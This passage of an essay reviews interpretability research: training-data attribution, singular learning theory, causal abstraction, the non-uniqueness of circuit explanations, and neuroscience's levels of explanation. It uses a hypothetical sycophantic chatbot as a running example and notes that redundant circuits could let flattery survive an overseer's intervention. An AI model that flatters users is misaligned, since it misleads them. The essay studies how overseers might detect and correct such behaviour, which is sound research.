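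Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2023 that grokking has three phases. The network memorises the answers, then forms a circuit that works for any pair of numbers, and finally loses the leftover memorisation through weight decay. In the decomposition, the largest contributions during memorisation came through the decoder, the layer that converts the network's internal state into an answer. Contributions through the attention and middle layers peaked next, and only then did the embedding layer, which turns each number into a vector, begin to matter. Its contribution kept growing slightly while the other layers' contributions shrank and weight decay came to outweigh the training examples. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers learn a useful representation first and that the outer layers then align with it.

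Sorting the same contributions by training example explains the run in terms of its data. After the network had memorised the training examples, they began to influence its predictions in a repeating pattern that followed the remainders, and the pattern sharpened as training went on. This suggests that the network had learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle, although researchers have found that networks use more than one algorithm for this task.

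To test their account of the layers, Eichin and colleagues copied the attention layer and the first linear layer of the finished model into a new network whose other parameters were random. When they trained this network, it generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. Copying only the attention layer had the same effect. Putting the finished model's outer layers into unfinished versions of the model improved accuracy by more than 15%, while transplanting other layers reduced it.

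These transplants are good evidence that the middle layers hold something reusable and that the outer layers adapt to it. The causal claim is supported by the transplants rather than the decomposition, which the researchers used to choose which layers to transplant. Narrowing down the experiments worth doing may be the most realistic use for the decomposition.

### Scaling up, and what gets lost

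Keeping the whole table is impossible for all but the smallest models. It has one entry for every combination of training step, parameter, training example and output. For the arithmetic transformer, with only about 100,000 parameters, that is roughly 90 trillion numbers per test question. Researchers therefore have to sum over some axes early or skip training steps. On the digit-reading network, the reconstruction stayed accurate when Eichin and colleagues used only the 60% of steps that had changed the loss most.

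They combined the two shortcuts to study EuroLLM-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They had 37 checkpoints but not the steps in between or the full training data, so at each checkpoint they simulated a single training step on a new batch of 3,072 text sequences in 35 languages. The simulated steps lowered the loss by 0.0006 on average, and the decomposition reproduced these changes with an average error of about 0.00000004. The analysis took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one GPU. Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came through the blocks of artificial neurons. After that, the attention layers became more important.

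This is a useful description of how the model learned, but a much smaller achievement than the one on arithmetic. Eichin and colleagues added up the gradients of all the text in a batch before calculating the scores, so their results for EuroLLM don't show which texts mattered. They also simulated training steps at only 37 moments, which leaves out nearly all of the real run. So far, the method has joined components, data and training only in very small models.

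ExPLAIND's data scores are also weak at predicting what happens when the training data change. To test this, researchers retrain a model on many subsets of its data and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual results, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For the network that tells cats from dogs, the correlation was 0.06 for ExPLAIND and 0.05 for two established methods: TracIn, which compares gradients at saved checkpoints, and TRAK, which estimates the effect of training data from a simplified version of the model. On handwritten digits, ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, except that it did best when the researchers left out one example at a time.

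Eichin and colleagues respond that the test measures how data affect an average training run, while their scores describe one specific run. That is a fair point, but this difference explains only part of the problem. Retraining the two-parameter model without A involves no randomness, yet A's share still has the wrong sign because the decomposition leaves out A's effect on B's later gradients.

MAGIC, a method that Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, includes such indirect effects. It calculates how the final result would change if an example had slightly more or less weight throughout training. In the two-parameter model, if A has weight w, the final prediction for (1, 1) is 2 − 0.25w². The slope at w = 1 is −0.5, so MAGIC would correctly show that A lowers the prediction. But even an exact slope can be misleading about a change as large as removing an example. Extending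 this slope to w = 0 gives 2.25, when the correct prediction is 2.00.

This gets much worse in a long training run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) compared MAGIC's scores with the results of retraining, using models with 86 million and 152 million parameters trained on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. On a full run of 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. When the researchers capped the growth of these numbers, the scores' correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, close to chance. Over windows of 100 steps, the correlation for the larger model was 0.86 to 0.99.

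Even the accurate rankings applied to only one run. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text barely correlated with the old one (−0.01 to 0.09). But one type of data, problems with worked solutions, was among the most influential in every run. When the researchers deleted all of these problems, the model solved none of its 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of random data.

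When a developer overseeing a chatbot wants to know why it flatters, an account of that chatbot's own training run is the right kind of explanation. But if the developer plans to delete the worst examples and retrain from a new random start, the ranking may be useless, and thinking in terms of types of data would be safer.

### From one attention head to its training data

Researchers can also choose one component and look for the training data that produced it, instead of decomposing everything. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads and for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. They adapted the influence function by making its target a score for how well the head performs its function, and by including only the head's own parameters in the gradients and the Hessian. To score an induction head, they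 repeated random strings of tokens and measured how strongly the head promoted the token that had followed the current one the first time.

They applied the method to four small Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, during the part of training in which the heads form. To test the scores, they retrained the models with the original random seeds and data order, either ignoring the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total) or inserting extra copies of them. Ignoring these samples slowed the development of the heads and copying them sped it up, while doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings of repeated letters.

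This is the connection the invented company lacked, and unlike ExPLAIND's data scores, it has passed an intervention test. But the same experiments show that such a connection can be of limited use for correcting a model. Whichever samples the researchers ignored or copied, the heads eventually became about equally strong. They still developed to some extent when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the data during a crucial period. The influential samples therefore affected how fast the heads formed, but not whether they formed. If the heads behind the company's flattery developed in the same way, removing the most influential conversations would only delay them.

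The kind of data mattered more than the particular samples here too. Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model extract patterns from the samples that most influenced the smallest model, and used the patterns to generate new training data. Inserting this data raised the induction heads' scores by 10% to 16% across the four models. For the largest model, it worked better than data based on that model's own most influential samples, which raised the score by less than 3%.

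Chen, Luo and Pan also found that in-context learning, the ability to use information from earlier in a text, rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. They take this as causal evidence that the heads are responsible for the ability. The evidence is suggestive, but the intervention changed the data, and repetitive text might also improve in-context learning in a way that doesn't involve the heads. The researchers concede that a hidden common cause is possible.

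The scores are also limited to a sample's direct effect on the chosen head. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so text that helps the earlier head also helps the induction head, but the method does not count this. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head stopped copying sequences during the experiments, possibly because other heads took over its role. Explaining one head by its training data may therefore not explain the whole mechanism. The researchers also calculated scores for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain those models to test the scores.

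### Structure as the link between data and behaviour

Other researchers hope to connect data and components through the shape of the loss around a model's parameters. They start from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings compute the same function.

The theory's central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and its loss is u² + v². The settings with a loss below some small ε form a disc, whose area shrinks in proportion to ε. If the loss is (u + v)² instead, raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the low-loss settings form a strip, whose area shrinks more slowly, in proportion to ε^½. The exponent of ε is λ, which is 1 for the disc and ½ for the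 strip. A lower λ means a simpler solution, whose parameters can vary more without changing what the model does.

In Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible parameter settings by how well they fit the data, λ helps to determine which solution wins. With n examples and an average loss of L, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

A simple solution can therefore beat a more accurate one if there isn't enough data. Suppose the behaviour developers want has an average loss 0.01 lower than a shortcut's, but a λ that is 10 higher. The shortcut wins until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples.

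Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that testing alone cannot provide assurance that an AI model is safe. They say developers shape a model's behaviour mainly by choosing its training data, but two models can do equally well on those data with different internal structures and then behave differently in new situations. In their view, developers also need to understand how data shape structure and how structure shapes generalisation.

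Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error has worked well so far. They reply that it also worked for steam engines until engineers raised pressures and temperatures. People then died in accidents, and safety came to depend on understanding thermodynamics. The comparison makes it plausible that AI will need a theory, but it doesn't support this theory in particular. The mathematics describes Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point to experiments in which the theory has still been a good guide.

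Many of these experiments belong to developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms in stages during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used the theory to predict that a training example's influence can change sign between stages. They confirmed this in a small network that learned about animals and plants. At first, examples of dogs helped the network learn about sparrows, because it was learning to tell animals from plants. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same examples made learning about sparrows harder. Briefly leaving out an example had the largest effect when its predicted influence peaked. In Pythia language models, the influence between opening and closing brackets also changed sign early in training.

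If an example's influence changes sign, a single total over training can hide what the example did. Example A in the two-parameter model contributed 0.50 at the first step and −0.25 at the second, and its total of 0.25 shows neither. Lee, Smith and colleagues criticise methods that add up influence along the training path for this reason. The criticism also applies to ExPLAIND's data scores, but not to the full table, which keeps the steps separate.

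In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to use the theory in reverse, by choosing a structure and calculating which data would produce it. They first estimated how much each part of a model would respond to a small change in the data. If χ is the table of these responses, dh is the change in the data and dμ is the resulting change in structure, then dμ = χ dh. Inverting χ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in structure.

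In a language model with 3 million parameters, Wang and Murfet used this to find the tokens most closely connected with the induction circuit. Giving these tokens two or four times their normal weight during training made the circuit form sooner. Giving them no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Chen, Luo and Pan found that the heads form anyway, which seems to conflict with this result, but they ignored only a small share of the samples for a limited time, whereas Wang and Murfet suppressed this kind of token throughout training.

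Wang and Murfet's second experiment is closer to what assurance requires, because it concerns behaviour on inputs absent from the training data. They trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets. The training data contained no sequences such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting. Wang and Murfet calculated which sequences would make each solution more complex, added more of them to the data, and trained 100 models on each version. With the original data, the models correctly rejected 31% of sequences like ")(" on average. Adding sequences that should make the nesting solution more complex reduced this to 0.4%, and all 100 models learned to count. Adding sequences that should make the counting solution more complex raised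 it to about 50%.

So they could influence which rule the models learned by using only examples on which both rules agree. However, one of the two changes worked for the wrong reason. The sequences that should have made counting more complex instead made both solutions simpler, nesting more than counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their equation holds only for very small changes in the data. An overseer who looked only at the outcome would have thought the theory was right.

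If these measurements capture a model's structure, they should agree with component explanations. There is some sign that they do. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by how a 14-million-parameter model responded to them and found 510 interpretable groups, about half of which matched features from sparse autoencoders. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested the agreement more directly on Pythia-1B. It used interventions to find a circuit that matches brackets, then measured the shape of the loss for all 144 attention heads and neuron blocks at 154 checkpoints.

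When a component's effect on the model's answers changed, the average steepness of the loss around its parameters tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, and steepness is a standard measure that doesn't depend on singular learning theory. A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to individual components, but it did not track the growth of circuit components that had already formed. Ji and colleagues also found that the usual way of estimating λ moves the parameters of a model this large so far that its predictions change, which casts doubt on earlier estimates for large models. For now, someone monitoring a training run could use the shape of the loss as an easily measured sign that something is changing, but would still need interventions to identify which components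 are responsible.

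## Is there a single correct explanation for different methods to agree on?

Ji and colleagues compared the shape of the loss with a circuit they had found through interventions, using the circuit as the reference. Most plans for combining explanations similarly assume that if several methods are applied to the same behaviour without error, their results should fit together, because they all describe the same mechanism.

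Researchers can count on there being a single correct explanation only if the evidence and the chosen criteria rule out all the others. This property is called identifiability, a term from statistics. If all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, we cannot identify either of them, since 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6. Measuring the sum again would not help, but learning their difference would.

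### When an algorithm explains a network

Researchers need a test of correctness to find out whether only one explanation is correct. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) presents such a test as a common language for research on components. A researcher thinks of a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and then changes each variable and its matching part. The algorithm explains the network if the two changes always have the same effect.

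A tiny network can show how this works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should return 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This function is called XOR, for "exclusive or". The network's two neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is h₁ − 2h₂, which we read as 1 if it is at least 0.5 and as 0 otherwise.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
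| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One candidate algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), and returns 1 if OR is true and AND is false. We can match OR to h₁ > 0 and AND to h₂ > 0. If we run the network on (0, 1) but replace h₂ with its value from a run on (1, 1), the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which we read as 0. The same swap in the algorithm makes OR and AND both true, so it also returns 0. The network and the algorithm give the same result for every other swap of this kind.

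Another algorithm counts the ones and returns 1 if the count is exactly one. If we match the count to h₁ alone, the algorithm fails the test. Running the network on (1, 1) with h₁ copied from (0, 1) gives −1, which we read as 0, but a count of one should produce 1. If we match the count to h₁ and h₂ together, every swap works. This network therefore has two correct explanations, but they don't conflict, because the count equals OR plus AND when we write true as 1 and false as 0.

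Agreement under interventions does not always show where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that locating the variables requires a stricter definition, which assigns each one a separate group of the network's parts.

### Thousands of explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can pass such tests in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons.

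Some researchers look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, for 45,543 explanations in all. Other researchers start with an algorithm and search for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried this with only two candidate algorithms and found that 159 ways of matching gates to neurons passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm.

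Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

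Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By this definition, most of the explanations they found are incompatible. But the definition also covers cases that are easy to reconcile. Suppose our XOR network had a spare copy of each neuron, with the same connections. It would still compute XOR if we deleted either the copies or the originals, so at least two circuits would pass the test. A full account would mention both. Running a circuit on its own shows that it is sufficient for the behaviour, but not that the rest of the network is unused.

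The counts are therefore better evidence that the tests are weak than that these networks lack a single mechanism. Weak tests are still a problem for oversight. If a chatbot had a spare circuit for flattery, it would keep flattering users after an overseer found one circuit and switched it off.

Méloux and colleagues think that whether uniqueness matters depends on what people want from an explanation. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that allows this. For those who want a unique explanation, choosing the simplest is not enough, because in the experiments this still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving anything out. They also consider that a unique explanation may be unattainable.

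The practical answer works best for tasks like detection, where an overseer can keep checking the explanation against new cases. It is less convincing for assurance, because explanations that agree on all the tested inputs may disagree on others.

### How flexible can the matching be?

In the XOR example, matching the algorithm to the network only meant checking whether a neuron was above zero. In a large network, a variable usually involves many neurons, so researchers train a map to find it. They nearly always use linear maps, which in effect rotate the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map is allowed, then under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task counts as an explanation of any network that performs the task.

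The proof requires the set of possible inputs to be countable, which is true of text. Each layer must preserve enough information to tell all the inputs apart, and every possible output must be reachable from it. The network also needs enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions, every layer contains the whole input in a scrambled form. Roughly speaking, a powerful enough map can unscramble the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce activations that make the network do the same. The match then gives no information about how the network itself finds the answer.

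Sutter and colleagues showed in practice that two rival algorithms can both fit the same network. They trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of items either both matched or both didn't. With linear maps, both algorithms fitted the early layers well and the third layer badly, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. That difference between layers disappeared with flexible maps, because both algorithms then fitted every layer almost perfectly. Even when the network's parameters were random, it agreed with an algorithm on more than 80% of swaps under the best map.

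Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences such as "Ann and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Ann". A flexible map perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained models. But the match broke down when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. Testing on new cases can therefore expose some spurious matches, but they know of no principled rule for how flexible a map may be.

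Insisting on linear maps does not solve the problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that some small recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear form. A linear map would miss this. Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes how they can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, a more flexible type of linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

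### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute between rival explanations concerns the remainder task that Eichin and colleagues used to study grokking. Adding hours on a clock is the same task with 12 as the divisor, so 9 + 7 = 4. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues concluded that a transformer trained on this task places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, an algorithm that became known as the Clock.

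In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues argued that some networks use a different algorithm, the Pizza. These networks average the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle. On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°, so the midpoint is at 240°. Doubling this angle gives 480°, which is a full turn plus 120°, or 4 o'clock.

Both algorithms produce the right answer, but they differ in how strongly they support it. For numbers a and b and a possible answer c, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the Pizza's support as

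|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

where k determines how quickly the numbers go round the circle. The Clock's support lacks the first factor. This factor shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle and reaches zero when they are opposite each other, like 1 and 7 on a clock, because their midpoint is then the centre of the circle. Networks get around this by using several circles with different values of k.

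Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that transformers with fixed attention learned the Pizza algorithm, while those with adjustable attention could learn the Clock algorithm. If two networks can learn different algorithms from the same data, a correct explanation of one may be wrong about the other.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only hour on a clock that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a rough set of candidates, and the right answer is the one all the groups support. On this account, both explanations could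 be right, because they describe two ways of carrying out the same algorithm.

Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), arguing that the Clock, as originally described, does not arise in practice. They trained 703 models and analysed all the neurons with the same value of k as a group, instead of one at a time. In the first layer of neurons, networks with fixed attention and networks with adjustable attention had nearly the same disc-shaped pattern, the one expected of a Pizza. They found this pattern even in a network that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had released as a Clock. That network's activity also depended on the distance between the two numbers, which was supposed to distinguish a Pizza from a Clock.

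The first reply makes the rival explanations compatible by describing them more abstractly, while the second offers evidence that one of them was wrong. If the second reply is right, existing tests can support a wrong explanation, because Nanda and colleagues had supported the Clock with ablation experiments. But both replies concern a very simple task, and it is unclear whether disputes about language models can be settled as clearly.

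### Is there a ground truth?

A correct explanation might exist even if current tests cannot single it out. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that each network has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of how its learned structures produce its behaviour. They adapt a well-known argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. In their version, an explanation that correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer is probably close to what the network computes.

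This is a good reason to believe that networks contain real structure, but a weaker reason to believe that only one explanation fits it, because the success of several equivalent descriptions would not be a miracle either. As an example of a faithful explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues now dispute. They also accept that the best explanation for a given person depends on that person's purposes and concepts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) go further in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* and reject the idea that a network has one true division into parts.

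In *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) makes the broader claim that questions about data, models and decisions all have a ground truth in the causal model of the relevant system. A causal model consists of variables, outside factors that affect them, an equation for each variable, and a probability distribution over the outside factors.

Karimi first argues that the true causal model is enough to answer every question. It determines what people will observe, what would happen if they intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. To answer the last type, one infers the outside factors from what actually happened, changes the variable of interest and recalculates. Karimi reduces the questions people ask about AI to six, two of each type, so the true model answers them all.

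The argument that the true model is also necessary is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a different causal model answered all six questions correctly. Karimi assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six, so this model must get at least one wrong, which contradicts the supposition.

The theorem depends almost entirely on that assumption. It also assumes that there is a unique true model, so it cannot show that one exists. Karimi presents the result as an ideal to aim for, like the best possible classifier, which developers can approximate but rarely have.

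The choice of variables is a further problem. One true causal model of our XOR network has variables for OR and AND, and another has a single variable for the count. Only with the first can we work out what would happen if AND alone changed. The proof compares models with the same variables, so it gives no reason to prefer either choice. Karimi agrees that no single choice of variables is correct for everyone, and recommends choosing variables that suit the people who will use the explanation.

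A single causal model doesn't cover everything either. Karimi's questions about data, such as why most successful applicants are male, concern the world the data came from. They belong to a different causal model from questions about the network's internal workings. None of the six questions is about which training examples produced a behaviour or when it arose.

For a neural network, though, we can imagine a causal model that would cover those questions too. Its variables would be the training examples, the parameters after each step and the activations for each prompt. Its equations would be the training procedure and the network's calculations, which developers can know exactly. The three teams at the invented company therefore have a common ground truth, and their findings cannot contradict each other if they are all true. But such a model would be far too large for anyone to understand,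 so people need summaries, and there can be many summaries of the same ground truth.

### When two explanations differ

Having several explanations is often harmless. They may describe one mechanism at different levels of detail, as the two accounts of our XOR network do, or in different terms. For example, Méloux and colleagues mention the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities and yield the same predictions. These cases don't count against unification, because translating one description into another is a way of unifying them.

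Other explanations differ because they answer different questions. The diagnoses of sycophancy by OpenAI and by Yang and colleagues are an example. This supports modest pluralism, but a framework could still connect the answers, as Chen, Luo and Pan connected attention heads with the training samples that influenced them.

Differences between explanations count against unification only if the explanations conflict and nobody can settle the conflict. Two explanations conflict if they answer the same question about the same model but imply different results for some experiment, as the Clock and the Pizza do. Researchers can usually settle such conflicts about neural networks, at least in principle, because they can set any activation to any value and run the model again. If two explanations imply the same result for every possible intervention, it is hard to see how they differ except in wording.

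This argument is weaker for large models, whose explanations are only approximate. Two summaries might each predict 95% of a chatbot's flattery and disagree about some of the rest, and further experiments might show only that both are sometimes wrong. That would not prove strong pluralism, because the full computation would still be a single account of the model. But overseers would have to work with imperfect summaries. Either summary might be good enough for detection, but for assurance, overseers should start by testing the prompts on which the two disagree, since at least one must be wrong there.

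## How does neuroscience join explanations at different levels?

Neuroscientists had to work with imperfect summaries of a very large network, the brain, long before large language models existed. They usually sort these summaries by level, from an animal's behaviour down to single molecules, and have argued for decades about how the levels fit together.

### Marr's three levels

Marr's *Vision* (1982) uses a cash register to distinguish three levels of explanation. The task level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds prices because addition has the properties that shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithm level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it follows. With Arabic numerals it can add the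 units first and carry to the tens, but Roman numerals would need a different procedure. The implementation level covers the physical parts, which may be metal wheels or transistors.

Some faults make sense only at one level. If a cash register has four wheels, its display goes from 99.99 to 00.00 when the bill reaches 100. We can predict this from the number of wheels but not from the rules of addition.

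Researchers dispute whether the levels can be studied separately, and Marr himself was ambivalent. Marr's early working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* divides the subject more finely, into "four nearly independent levels of description". In *Vision*, Marr asked whether the levels were really independent and answered "Not really". He still thought the task was largely independent of the algorithm and the hardware, since it depends only on the problem to be solved. He illustrated this with a formula for filtering an image, which a piece of retina and a silicon chip both roughly carry out. The algorithm depends much more on the hardware. To find the frequencies in a signal, someone with a digital computer will use the fast Fourier transform, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical method.

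Even the task is easy to study separately only if we already know what it is. A shopkeeper can tell us what a cash register is for, but neuroscientists have to infer what a brain region is for, partly from its structure and activity. Bechtel and Shagrir's *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis* defends keeping the levels distinct because each contributes something different. The task level, for example, relates a mechanism to the wider environment that determines what it needs to compute. Keeping the levels distinct is compatible with using evidence from one level to correct a mistake at another.

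Trained networks have the same problem. Developers know which loss they minimised, but the loss does not determine which task a network has learned, as Wang and Murfet showed with their bracket models.

### Spatial memory and mosaic unity

Marr's levels are three descriptions of one system, whereas Carl Craver's are wholes and their parts. Craver points out in *Levels* (2015) that an algorithm is not located inside a computation the way a receptor is located inside a synapse. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), he argued that neuroscience has a "mosaic unity", in which different fields contribute partial explanations of the same mechanism. Each explanation limits what the others can be, but no single theory covers the whole mechanism.

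The main example is how rodents remember places, which *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver, 2002) describes at four levels. At the top, a mouse learns its way around. One level down, the hippocampus, a brain region, forms a map of the surroundings. Below that, the synapses, the junctions between neurons, strengthen through a process called long-term potentiation (LTP). At the bottom are the molecules that start this process, including NMDA receptors.

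An explanation at one level can constrain an explanation at another. In 1949, Donald Hebb proposed that memories form when a synapse strengthens because the neurons on both sides are active together. If Hebb was right, something at the synapse has to detect that both are active. The NMDA receptor can do this. When the sending neuron releases the chemical glutamate, the receptor opens a pore, but magnesium ions block the pore unless the receiving neuron is already active. Calcium can flow in and set off the reactions that strengthen the synapse only when both conditions are met. Hebb's proposal therefore restricts which molecules could detect this joint activity, and the conditions under which a synapse can strengthen are restricted in turn by the receptor's properties.

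Neuroscientists test links between levels by intervening at one level and measuring at another. In the early 1970s, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky put rats in a maze and recorded from single neurons in the hippocampus. Some neurons, now called place cells, fired whenever the rat was in a particular spot and facing a particular way. Later researchers recorded from 70 to 150 cells at once and could predict the rat's path. But these recordings alone don't show that the rat uses place cells to navigate, because something else might drive both the cells and the navigation.

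Two experiments with genetically altered mice addressed this question. In 1996 researchers deleted the gene for one part of the NMDA receptor, but only in one region of the hippocampus. In 1999 another group made adult mice produce more NMDA receptors of the type most common in young mice.

| Level | Mice without the gene | Mice with more "young" receptors |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Had difficulty learning where a platform was hidden in a pool | Learned faster and remembered for longer |
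| Hippocampal map | Place cells responded to larger, less sharply defined areas | No result reported |
| Synapses | No LTP under normal conditions | LTP like that of young mice |
| Molecules | Lacked working NMDA receptors in that region | Larger currents through the receptors |

The deletion might have harmed the neurons in some unrelated way, but that would not explain why the other change improved learning. Craver concludes that recording, removing and enhancing provide much stronger evidence together because each makes up for weaknesses in the others.

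Researchers made these connections without deriving the psychology of learning from chemistry. According to Craver's *Beyond reduction*, fields generally integrate their research in this way, each adding constraints to a description of a mechanism with several levels. In this case, the description is still incomplete. When Craver wrote about these experiments, researchers had not agreed on how LTP worked. They have also disagreed about what the pool test measures, with answers including spatial learning, the formation of a map and mere performance in the pool. If laboratories use one name for different abilities, their findings may not be about the same mechanism.

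### Do psychological models fit into the mosaic?

A psychologist might explain face recognition with a diagram of boxes and arrows in which one box stores familiar faces. *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (Piccinini and Craver, 2011) calls such an account a "mechanism sketch". It describes what the parts do but leaves out some facts about their structure. The diagram becomes a full mechanistic explanation once neuroscientists fill in these facts. For instance, they might show that the faces are stored in part of a brain region called the fusiform face area.

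*Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) challenges this. Psychologists and neuroscientists start from different theories, use different basic concepts and test their models on different phenomena, so their models may not fit together neatly. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects more narrowly that Piccinini and Craver need to show what psychological explanations are, but instead argue about how psychologists should support them. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends Piccinini and Craver against several critics but adds that psychological explanations also describe the structure of a task. If that structure does not depend on the mechanism, the two kinds of explanation remain distinct.

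For someone overseeing a chatbot, it matters whether the boxes in a diagram of how it works correspond to anything in the network. A diagram with a box for "notices that the user is wrong" might predict the chatbot's replies very well, but it doesn't show where to intervene if no set of components does what the box describes.

### Are there tidy levels at all?

Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, argue that nature has no universal hierarchy of the kind ecology textbooks often present, in which molecules make up cells, cells make up organisms and organisms make up populations. Tissues contain both cells and the large molecules that hold them together, and ecosystems contain individual molecules of waste. Causes also skip levels, as when one animal influences another through a pheromone.

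Sometimes a thing's properties depend partly on what is around it. Potochnik and McGill describe a fish that is camouflaged as a fallen leaf. Its camouflage depends on its shape and colour, but also on real leaves in the stream and on predators that hunt by sight, so we could examine every cell of the fish and still not know whether it was camouflaged.

They recommend thinking about scale, which is continuous, instead of discrete levels. In one of their examples, two bird species compete for nesting sites, so within 10 metres, more of one species means fewer of the other. Over 10 kilometres the relationship reverses, because both species prefer coniferous forests. The findings of an accurate study at one scale would therefore be wrong at the other.

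Craver also rejects the idea of a single hierarchy of levels that applies everywhere. According to *Levels*, a cell is at a lower level than the hippocampus only if it contributes to something that this hippocampus does, and it makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus is at a higher level than part of a kidney. Potochnik and McGill reply that levels defined in this way change with the mechanism under study, so they cannot support general claims about how nature or science is organised. That seems right, but it barely affects the work on spatial memory, which needs only levels within a single mechanism. It also suggests that AI researchers shouldn't assume that neurons, attention heads and layers are the right units for every behaviour.

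### One theory of the brain

Levy (2016), in *The unity of neuroscience*, finds Craver's ideal of mosaic unity too minimal. He proposes a "flat" unity based on patterns that recur across the nervous system, rather than on levels. One such pattern is normalisation, a standard computation in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours.

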